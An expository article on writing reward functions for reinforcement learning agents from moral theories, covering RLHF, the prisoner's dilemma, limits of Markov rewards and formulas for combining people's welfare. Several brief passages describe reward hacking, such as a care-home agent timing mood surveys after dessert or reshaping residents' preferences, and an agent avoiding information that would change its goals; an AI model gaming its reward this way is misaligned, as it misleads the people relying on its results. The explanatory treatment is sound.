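# Writing Reward Functions from Moral Philosophy, Psychology and Economics

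## Reward functions and the moral theories they draw on

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers, so a designer who wants the agent to behave decently has to write a rule that gives decent behaviour higher numbers. Researchers have tried this for sharing scarce resources, respecting a patient's consent to treatment, and not throwing rubbish at other people. Each attempt needs an account of what it means to act well, and designers have taken theirs from moral philosophy, the psychology of moral judgment and economics.

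### How an agent learns from reward

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment presents a state, which is the situation the agent faces at that moment, and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and pays out a reward, which may depend on the old state, the action and what followed. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, meaning the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the return from time t onwards as

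G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a delivery robot can leave a parcel with a neighbour straight away, for a reward of 2, or walk on and hand it to the right person, for a reward of 0 followed by 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so the robot learns to walk on. With γ = 0.5, walking on is worth only 1.5, so the robot learns to leave the parcel with the neighbour. The designer could add a moral reward, a part of the reward meant to express a moral value rather than the task itself. If this is a penalty of 1 for disturbing someone, the neighbour option is worth only 1, and the robot learns to walk on even with γ = 0.5. If the penalty is 0.4, the neighbour option is worth 1.6, and the robot still disturbs the neighbour. Whether a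 penalty is large enough to change an agent's behaviour depends on the rewards it can get from other actions.

An agent has no incentive to consider anything the designer leaves out of the reward function. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

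The same vocabulary fits language models, with some adjustment. Yang and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of a word), and the new state as the old text with that token added. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, and γ is commonly 1. A moral reward for a language model therefore tends to be a single score for the whole answer.

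### Written rewards and learned rewards

A designer can write the reward function by hand, as in the parcel example, or train a second model to supply it. Writing it by hand works well when a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or code that must pass a test. Few people could write down what makes one reply to a grieving stranger better than another in a form a program could check, but people can often say which of two replies they prefer.

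Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds on that ability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's choices between alternative responses to the same prompt and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. In the usual formula for the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the person has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to about 73% if A's score is 1 higher than B's, and to about 88% if it is 2 higher.

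The moral meaning of the scores is harder to establish. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the feedback behind them is noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next. Lambert adds that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct, only better than the other. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, object that the raters may be unrepresentative and that nobody states the values the model learns from them. They propose writing the moral reward explicitly, so that anyone can read it. They concede that an explicit reward needs a particular environment with known actions and consequences, whereas people can compare responses on any subject. A third source of reward, now common, is another language model acting as judge, sometimes guided by a constitution (a written statement of values and rules).

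### The prisoner's dilemma

Explicit moral rewards are easiest to see in a game small enough to write out in full. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Tennant and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
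| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always gets one more point by defecting, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both players defect for this reason, each scores 1, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly, which changes the returns from cooperating and defecting. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against this opponent, steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, while steady defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 30 for cooperation and 13 for defection. With γ = 0.2, they are 3.75 and 4.25, and the break-even point is γ = 1/3. So an agent that cares only about its own points can learn to cooperate if it is patient and its opponent retaliates.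 When an experimenter reports that a "moral" agent cooperates, the moral part of the reward may therefore have contributed nothing to the cooperation.

The game is a simplified model, but researchers keep using it because it contains a real conflict between private gain and common benefit and makes every consequence explicit. They still use games of this kind to train moral dispositions into language models, as in the 2026 conference paper *Pedagogical Games*.

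### What the moral theories evaluate

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry, classic utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain, with everyone's counted equally. The obvious way to apply this to the game is to reward the agent with the sum of both players' points, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when only one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. This removes the dilemma, because cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the other player does. The reward is also the same regardless of which player gets the 4 and which gets the 0.

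Deontologists judge acts against norms, which are rules about what is required, permitted or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) says that on the most familiar versions of deontology, some choices are wrong however good their effects, so a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. In the game, Tennant and colleagues use the norm "do not defect against an opponent who previously cooperated" and penalize the agent for breaking it. An agent with only this reward is not rewarded for points, its own or anyone else's.

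Virtue ethics concerns the character a person has and should have, such as whether they are honest or generous. A single move is poor evidence of a player's character, because a dishonest or selfish player also cooperates when it benefits them. A reward based on virtue ethics would have to respond to a player's pattern of conduct over many situations.

Contractualists ask what terms people could accept. In T. M. Scanlon's formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. A principle that let one player defect at will seems easy for the player left with 0 to reject, and a principle of mutual cooperation much harder. But that judgment depends mostly on what counts as reasonable, which can't be computed from the payoff table.

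Of these theories, utilitarianism most resembles a reward function, since it also tells an agent to maximise a quantity. The resemblance can mislead, because the classic theory makes several claims at once. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism lists eleven, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others. Anyone who adds up the points in the game takes a position on several of these claims without arguing for it, for instance by assuming that one player's point matters exactly as much as the other's. The other theories face a more basic obstacle. A reward is a number on a scale, but *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) explains that good and bad come in degrees while right and wrong do not.

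### What psychology and economics add

Moral psychologists study how people actually make moral judgments, whereas philosophers argue about how they ought to make them. The psychologists' findings give a designer specific judgments to imitate, or at least a way to predict which behaviour people will find acceptable. Reinforcement learning already had a link to psychology, having taken the term "reward" from experiments on how animals learn from the consequences of their actions. But Lambert recalls Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", so even an accurate model of what people choose does not settle what they, or an agent, should choose.

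The usual justification for turning preferences into a reward comes from economics. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem shows that if a person's preferences among risky options are consistent in certain ways, numbers called utilities can represent them, and the person will always prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Lambert doubts that people meet these conditions, because their preferences change over time, are sometimes circular, and depend on how a screen displays the options.

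The difficulty grows when several people are involved. A social welfare function is a formula that turns the welfare of several people into one score, so it requires some way of comparing one person's welfare with another's. Jones's choices show what Jones prefers, but not whether Jones wants it more than Smith wants the opposite. Utilitarians have long debated this problem without settling it. Social choice theorists have also proved that no procedure for combining preferences can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

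Economists can also write moral concern into one person's utility. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a weighted sum for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first:

total utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × moral payoff

Here w is the weight on morality, and the moral payoff is what the player would get if both players followed the same strategy. With the payoffs in the table, w at one half and an opponent who is sure to cooperate, defecting scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and cooperating scores 3. An agent with this utility therefore cooperates without giving any direct weight to the other player's welfare. This utility reflects a different moral theory from the utilitarian sum, although both lead to the same move.

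### From logic to learning

Early work in machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave toward people and other machines, mostly used logic rather than reward functions. Programmers wrote principles as explicit statements, and the program reasoned from them to an acceptable action. These methods dominated the field as it grew quickly after a 2006 workshop. Most of this work was what the ethicist Wendell Wallach calls "top-down", meaning that it started from a philosophical theory, whereas "bottom-up" work starts from data and lets the machine learn.

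Reinforcement learning entered the field in the mid-2010s. Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) is an early example, and a modest number of papers followed between 2016 and 2019. As Knoks and Slavkovik reconstruct the reasoning behind these papers, moral good is one more goal for the user to specify, so a designer can put it in the reward function and leave the rest to standard algorithms. They find this sensible but very general, and complain that it has sidelined moral philosophy.

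*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) found that researchers most often put the ethics in the reward function, which has 22 entries in the review's table of modified components, against 8 for the policy. The review searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and got 605 hits. It reports narrowing these to 62 relevant papers, though its methods section gives the final number as 48. Publications rose steadily from 2020 to a peak in 2023, the last full year of the search.

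Vishwanath and colleagues also sorted the papers by moral theory. Their table has 12 entries under consequentialism (one of them a duplicate), 12 under deontology and 4 under virtue ethics. Another 13 rely on the values of human experts or users, and 5 have no identifiable theory. There is no row for contractualism. They attribute the dominance of consequentialism and deontology to convenience, since both are arguably easier to codify.

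The reviewers found that most of the papers never state their ethics explicitly, so the five unclassified entries greatly undercount the papers that don't name a theory. The reviewers had to infer the theory, and they classified a paper as consequentialist by default if it had no explicit rules or norms. Some of the 12 consequentialist entries may therefore reflect only the fact that reinforcement learning maximises something. The table is a fair guide to which designs people build, but a much weaker guide to which moral theories they hold, or whether they had one in mind.

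The experiments were hard to compare. Few teams used the same test environment, and most compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics, which cannot show whether one theory works better than another. Some examples were only loosely moral, such as a robot chef learning which meals its owner likes. Vishwanath and colleagues warn of "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods based on the developers' own moral sensibilities, and ask researchers to report their assumptions.

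A designer first has to choose and name a moral theory, or a description of human judgment, and express it as a reward that the agent's environment can supply. If theories or people's judgments conflict, the designer also has to combine them. The next step is to train the agent and test it, preferably in situations that were not used to write the reward. The agent's score on its own reward measures how well the training went, but not whether the designer chose a good theory or translated it accurately.

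## Which moral requirements a reward can express

Before choosing reward values, a designer should check whether any values could express the moral requirement. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. Some moral requirements provably cannot be expressed this way, and others can be expressed only if the agent has a memory. A few lines of algebra will often show whether a requirement can be expressed, with much less effort than a training run.

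### Degrees of good and bad

Knoks and Slavkovik sort moral vocabulary into four families and ask which parts of a reinforcement learner each family can describe. Deontic words, such as "right", "wrong" and "forbidden", express verdicts, which do not come in degrees. Evaluative words, such as "good", "bad" and "better", are used to grade and compare. Fittingness words, such as "justified", concern whether a response suits the situation. The last family concerns reasons, the considerations that count for or against an action.

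| Part of the system | Deontic | Evaluative | Fittingness | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a state, taken by itself | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An action in a state, as part of a policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The reward | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row matters most to someone writing a reward. A reward of −5 is worse than −2, and 0 is neutral. Badness works the same way, but wrongness has no neutral point. An action is right if it belongs to the policy with the highest moral return. (The table also allows verdicts on single actions, but the text explains only how to reach them through the policy.) Suppose a care robot gets −5 for reading a patient's diary, but what it learns lets it earn 6 more for better care. Reading the diary is then part of the best policy, so it is right by this standard, even if the designer meant the −5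 as a ban.

"Good in some respect" is a closer match for a reward, but an ordinary reward represents only one respect. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, a person breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the person still owes the friend an apology because the promise mattered. If a designer gives 100 for the rescue and subtracts 5 for the broken promise, the agent receives only the total of 95, which doesn't show that an apology is owed. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore prefer a separate moral reward for each consideration.

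They also want designers to keep moral rewards separate from the task reward. They criticize an experiment in which Pac-Man learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts, because the learned reward combined the penalty for eating ghosts with points for eating dots. A tester who sees only the combined reward cannot tell how much moral reward the agent gave up, though an engineer may reasonably reply that Pac-Man left the ghosts alone either way.

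### Cake or Death

Knoks and Slavkovik apply the scheme to Cake or Death, a puzzle by Stuart Armstrong. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) turned the puzzle into a learning problem. An agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 in the "cake" world, killing earns 3 in the "death" world, and everything else earns 0. The agent can act at once or first ask a companion, who reveals which world it is in.

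If the agent thinks the two worlds equally likely, baking at once is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and killing at once is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking first is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. Abel and colleagues wanted to fix a flaw in Armstrong's version, where an agent could do better by avoiding information that would change its goals. In their version, the true ethical reward is a fixed but hidden fact about the world, and avoiding information does not make it easier to earn.

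Knoks and Slavkovik object that the agent asks only because asking has the highest expected reward, which makes its good behaviour incidental. They also find the underlying moral theory very odd, since killing people is the morally best act in the death world. The arithmetic supports their objections, since without a companion the agent kills because 1.5 is more than 0.5. Even with a companion, it kills if the discount factor γ is below 0.75, because the reward after asking comes one step later and is worth only 2γ. All this follows from the designer's decision to put a 3 and a 1 on the same scale. The example achieves its purpose of showing that an agent can have an incentive to ask about ethics, but it does not show how to write a moral reward.

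### Equal treatment of two applicants

Some moral requirements apply to combinations of actions. Suppose an agent decides on two equally qualified applicants, one after the other, and fairness requires it to accept both or reject both. When the agent reaches the second applicant, the state contains that applicant's file but no record of the first decision.

Let a₁ and r₁ be the rewards for accepting and rejecting the first applicant, and a₂ and r₂ those for the second, with any discounting already included. The four policies have these returns:

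- accept both: a₁ + a₂
- reject both: r₁ + r₂
- accept only the first: a₁ + r₂
- accept only the second: r₁ + a₂

The returns of the two fair policies add up to a₁ + a₂ + r₁ + r₂, and so do the returns of the two unfair ones. If both fair policies are optimal, each has the maximum return, M, so the returns of the unfair policies also add up to 2M. Neither of those returns can exceed M, so both equal M. Any Markov reward that makes both fair policies optimal therefore makes both unfair policies optimal too. Because the two sums are equal, no Markov reward can rank both fair policies above both unfair ones, even if the fair policies are allowed to have different returns.

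If the designer gave a reward of 1 for each acceptance, the agent would accept both applicants, but equality would only be a by-product of rewarding acceptance. If filling the second place turned out to reduce the reward by 2, the agent would accept the first applicant and reject the second, with no penalty for the unfairness.

The designer can fix this by adding the history to the state. "Second applicant" becomes two states, "second applicant, first accepted" and "second applicant, first rejected", and the designer gives a reward of 1 for a matching decision and 0 for a mismatch. Both fair policies then earn more reward than both unfair ones, and the reward is Markov again. A language model's state already includes all the text so far, so it contains the first decision unless the two applicants appear in separate conversations.

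How much the agent has to learn depends on how much history the requirement needs. A full record of 20 yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible versions, and the agent may have to learn what to do in each. Often a summary is enough. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) discusses an agent that hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children. It can do so in about 282 billion orders, but an equal split depends only on how many doughnuts each child has had, and there are 2,925 possible sets of counts along the way. The paper also proposes an algorithm, FairQCM, that generates imagined experiences so that the agent needs fewer real ones.

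An equal split at the end may not be fair enough. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, country A gets 40,000 vaccine doses over two months, and then country B gets 40,000 over the next two. B gets the same total but has to wait while A is protected. Somebody therefore has to make a moral decision about how often to check for fairness.

In a system that runs for years, even the counts keep growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight, which keeps the remembered totals bounded. If the weight falls by a tenth each month, a child who gets one doughnut a month never has a remembered total above 10. This makes learning more practical, but old injustices count for less as time passes.

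### General limits of Markov rewards

The applicants case has the same structure as an example that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) used to prove a more general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether a task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible courses of events. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets were inexpressible, and inexpressible sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed widely from one another.

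Another of their examples is relevant to duties that require only a minimum. In a moral version of it, a robot must visit at least one of two patients. A reward of 1 per visit correctly ranks visiting neither lowest, but it also ranks visiting both above visiting one, so the robot has an incentive to do more than the duty requires. Without memory, no reward can make the three acceptable policies (visiting either patient or both) equally good and visiting neither worse. A reward also can't distinguish between policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. If nobody offers a bribe, a guard who would refuse one earns the same reward as a guard who would take it, though a virtue ethicist would see a large difference between them.

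Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that checks whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, finds one. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a power of the problem's size. But the designer has to provide a complete model of a finite environment and either a list of acceptable policies or a ranking. Hardly anyone has these for a chatbot or a car. They also prove that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that works in a simulator may not work in a hospital.

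Using more than one reward helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies (those that make no random choices). For the two applicants, one reward could give 1 for accepting the first and −1 for accepting the second, while another gives the reverse. If the designer requires that neither total fall below zero, the only deterministic policies that pass are those that treat both applicants the same. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an agent that tosses a coin for each applicant also passes, averaging zero on both rewards, yet treats the applicants differently half the time.

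*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) considers preferences among whole histories and among gambles whose outcomes are histories. It proves that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and each of the five conflicts with some moral view.

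| Axiom | Requirement | A moral view that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy are sometimes incomparable |
| Transitivity | Rankings do not run in a circle | The requirements on populations discussed below |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged | A cap on average harm |
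| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | An absolute ban, on which no chance of murder is small enough |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories can weaken a preference between them but not reverse it | Equal treatment, where the better second decision depends on the first |

A moral view can break an axiom without being confused. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that designers who believe rewards capture all goals can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

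Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three kinds of task that designers often want. The first has several objectives, and they proved that a single Markov reward can represent only a weighted sum of them. They compared this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who derived a weighted sum of people's utilities from a few conditions on group preferences. If each objective is one person's welfare over time, a designer can express a utilitarian total, but usually can't express a strict order of priority or the goal of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. This is because whom the agent should help next may depend on how much each person has already received.

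Risk aversion is similarly hard to express in a reward. A designer may prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, replacing the original reward with another Markov reward cannot build the standard forms of risk aversion into the agent's total reward across all possible courses of events.

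They call the remaining tasks modal, because they concern what is possible and not only what happens. Their example is an instruction that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state. A moral counterpart would be that a patient must always be able to withdraw consent. In one known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalize them. But no ordinary reward expresses the requirement in every environment, so the designer has to make a new list for each one.

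These results apply to the standard reward, not to reinforcement learning as a whole. Skalse and Abate point to special algorithms that handle many of these tasks. Their test is also strict, because it requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one on top. The results seem much less restrictive if only the top policy matters, and a well-known argument in moral philosophy relies on this.

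### Turning any theory into a ranking

Some philosophers hold that any moral theory can be "consequentialised", or rewritten as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. To do this for a ban on lying, they count the lie as part of the outcome and rank every outcome where the agent lies below every outcome where it doesn't. An agent that picks the best available outcome then obeys the ban whenever it can. The ranking often has to be specific to the agent. Many people think it wrong to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two, so an agent's ranking has to place one killing by that agent below two killings by someone else.

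In reinforcement learning, a reward can express, in a weak sense, any single policy that uses neither memory nor chance. The designer assigns a reward of 1 to the prescribed action in each state and 0 to any other action, which makes the prescribed policy optimal. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, so the reward only records those judgments and gives no guidance in a state the designer did not consider.

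Bowling and colleagues offer a more general construction. If preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for an event can be the change it makes in that utility. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

The philosophers' argument gives an engineer good reason not to dismiss duty-based theories as impossible to express in rewards. But it does not supply a rule that is short enough to write down, uses information the agent has, and extends to new cases. Adding rewards over time can also change the theory. Suppose each lie has a reward of −1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent must either lie now or lie at each of the next two steps. Lying now totals −1, while waiting totals −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71, so the agent lies now. A deontologist who thinks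 each lie is wrong in itself would not accept that calculation.

Vishwanath and colleagues classified a paper as deontological if the agent's designers wrote down norms, even if the agent then maximised a utility function. The label therefore describes where the utility values came from, and an agent in such a paper may still break a norm whenever doing so increases its total utility.

### Rankings of populations

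A reward commits the designer to one consistent ranking, and for some moral questions every consistent ranking has a consequence that most people reject. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. The simplest of them combines four plausible requirements, and an example with numbers brings out the conflict:

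1. Start with 1,000 people at a welfare of 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Everyone already there is better off and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse.
2. Put everyone at 2 instead. If the added group was large enough, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.
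4. But 1,000 excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so the population in step 1 is at least as good as the one in step 3.

The ranking is circular, so no reward can satisfy all four requirements. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people does not help, because their choices between pairs of options contain the same conflict. He recommends that high-stakes systems explicitly represent uncertainty about which outcome is better. Even then, if the circle has n steps, the probability of violating at least one requirement is at least 1/n, which is 25% here.

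The theorem applies directly only where an agent's choices affect who exists. A tutoring program, for example, never has to compare populations of different sizes. Eckersley mentions medical systems that trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility, and he thinks the trolley problems often put to self-driving cars are a tiny portion of what those cars will face. He expects similar conflicts between other values, such as freedom and fairness, and cites some impossibility results on fairness, but the population theorem does not establish those conflicts. His remedy is also incomplete, because an agent that cannot rank its options must still do something. It could wait, choose at random or ask a human, and he concedes that none of these is ideal. Asking a human seems sensible for a rare decision about people's lives, with or without the theorem.

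### The cost of computing the best action

A reward may express the right theory and still set a problem that no machine can solve in time. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients, which allow 2³⁰ − 1, or about 1.07 billion, possible salads. If the flavours interact, a diner judging one salad per second would need about 34 years to find the best. Actions whose consequences interact pose the same kind of problem. Stenseke finds that most problems set by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics become intractable, especially if the agent must meet the ideal exactly, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. When they proposed the Cake or Death model, Abel and colleagues acknowledged the similar difficulty that no general method can compute the best policy when information is hidden and there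 is no time limit.

Stenseke's conclusion is sound, but it concerns only exact solutions in the worst case, and people fall short of every moral ideal too. An approximate solution can still be good enough. For example, a diner who simply picks ingredients they like quickly gets a decent salad, though some of the ingredients may clash. The results also give a designer little reason to prefer one of the three moral theories, since all of them face computational difficulties. The results matter most when time is short, as in Stenseke's example of a self-driving ambulance.

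They also make Skalse and Abate's strict test look more reasonable. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy. The agent will probably end up with a worse one, so the designer needs to know how the reward ranks those policies too.

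## Rewards built on people's welfare

A designer who wants an agent to benefit people has to decide whose welfare counts, what welfare consists of, how to measure it, and how to combine the welfare of different people. The code has to contain some answer to each question, even if the designer never considers it.

### Whose welfare counts

Researchers usually replace the single reward with a list of numbers, one for each person the agent affects. If a delivery robot's list covers only customers, the robot loses no reward for waking the neighbours at midnight.

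The entries need not be individual people. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) trained a traffic-light controller to be fair to four roads, using the total waiting time on each. A road where one driver waits thirty minutes therefore counts the same as a road where thirty drivers wait one minute each. In another of their tests, the "users" are two species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, and the numbers are population densities. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) apply the same approach to gold, gems and stones, and to seven products in an online shop. These tests show whether an algorithm can balance several numbers, but they are weak evidence about fairness to people, because objects such as gems can't be harmed by being neglected.

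### What can stand for welfare

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well, and each suggests different reward signals. Suppose an agent plans the days of residents in a care home.

Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain. The agent could ask residents to rate their mood from 0 to 10 and use the rating as its reward. If it also chooses when to ask, it may learn to ask just after dessert, which raises the ratings without improving anyone's day. Ratings are also hard to compare, because a resident who has expected little for years may give a painful day a 7.

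On the preference account, people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Their choices are the obvious evidence of what they want, but a resident may choose television every afternoon because nobody mentioned the choir. An agent rewarded for satisfying preferences can also earn reward by changing them, for instance by encouraging a taste for whatever is easiest to provide. Economists often measure the strength of a preference by what a person would pay. By that measure, a rich resident who offers £50 for the window seat wants it ten times as much as a poor one who offers £5, though the seat may matter far more to the poor one.

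Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The agent could measure health by steps walked and friendship by hours spent in company, but it might then fill a shy resident's week with strangers. The designer also has to choose what goes on the list and how much each item counts, perhaps against the residents' own wishes.

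Most of these failures are measurement problems and do not refute the theory behind the signal. A hedonist would agree, for example, that waiting until after dessert to ask people how happy they are does not make them happier.

Real projects use proxies too. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends mothers weekly automated voice messages about health. Health workers can phone only some of the mothers each week, and a policy decides which ones. The model tracks each mother's engagement with the programme. Engagement is easy to record every week, but listening to every message may not make a mother healthier.

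### Four ways to add it up

With one person, there is nothing to add up. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives this as the reason why ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the normative questions that arise when there are several people. For n people with welfare u₁ to uₙ, four formulas are common:

- The utilitarian sum is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- Maximin takes the smallest of the numbers, min(u₁, …, uₙ), and so looks only at the worst-off person.
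- The Nash product is u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. Many papers use its nth root, the geometric mean, which ranks sure outcomes in the same order.
- Generalised Gini welfare is w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, where u₍₁₎ is the welfare of the worst-off person, u₍₂₎ that of the next, and so on. The weights are positive, get smaller at each step and add up to 1.

Three policies for three people show how much depends on the formula.

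| Policy | Welfare of the three people | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| B | 7, 7, 5 | 19 | **245** | 5 |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 216 | **6** |

Moving from A to B lowers two people's welfare by 3 points each and raises the third person's by 4. The sum falls by 2, but the product rises because the third person's welfare becomes five times as high, while the others keep 70% of theirs. Moving from B to C lowers the first two people's welfare by 1 point each and raises the third person's by 1, and only that gain counts under maximin.

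Gini welfare can favour any of the three policies, depending on its weights. Because the two better-off people are equal under every policy, only the weight on the worst-off person, w₁, matters. Policy A scores 10 − 9w₁, B scores 7 − 2w₁ and C scores 6, so A is best if w₁ is below 3/7, B if it is between 3/7 and 1/2, and C if it is above 1/2. In their 2020 experiments, Siddique and colleagues halved the weight at each step up from the worst-off person, which for three people gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and makes C best. They used the same rule for 16 computers sharing a network, where the better-off eight together have about 0.4% of the weight, so their welfare has little effect on the score.

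Much of the disagreement concerns the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement as long as the first person remains better off. Gini welfare and the Nash product satisfy this principle, but the sum of welfare does not. Utilitarians favour giving money to the poor because a pound does more for a poor person, but they argue that the welfare numbers already include that effect and that counting it again would be a mistake. Prioritarians answer that a point of welfare itself matters more when it goes to someone who has little of it. Maximin takes this to an extreme that few people accept, since it ranks (6, 6, 6) above (1,000, 1,000, 5.9).

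A designer can also treat the choice as a dial. Kim, Moondra and colleagues use the generalised p-mean,

((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

which is the ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0 and the minimum as p goes to −∞. In the example, B is best for every p from about −3.1 to 0.65, and at any other setting it still reaches at least 83% of the best available score. Kim and colleagues look for small sets of policies with this property, so that officials can compare a few options without first agreeing on p. In the ARMMAN problem, a single well-chosen policy reached 92% of the best score at every p, and two policies reached 98%. A policy picked at random averaged 48%. The candidates were all policies that the researchers had already trained, so a better one may exist outside the set. A high percentage can also hide a real loss, since the worst-off person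 under B has 5 and could have had 6.

### Scales and zero points

Suppose someone now measures the third person's welfare in units a third the size. The welfare numbers for A, B and C become (10, 10, 3), (7, 7, 15) and (6, 6, 18). Nobody's life has changed, but C now has the highest sum and B the highest minimum. Every product triples, so B still has the highest product.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that gathers gold, gems and swords. When trained on a weighted sum, the agent tended to neglect swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, it went after swords and ignored gems. An agent trained on Nash welfare collected about the same mix at both sword values. This consistency helps in practice when nobody knows how to compare one person's units with another's.

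The Nash product, however, requires zero welfare to have a definite meaning. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare in the original example does not change which policies have the highest sum, minimum or Gini welfare, but the policy with the highest product changes from B (now 4,335) to A (4,400). The designer therefore has to say what kind of life counts as zero, and the formula makes no sense for lives below it.

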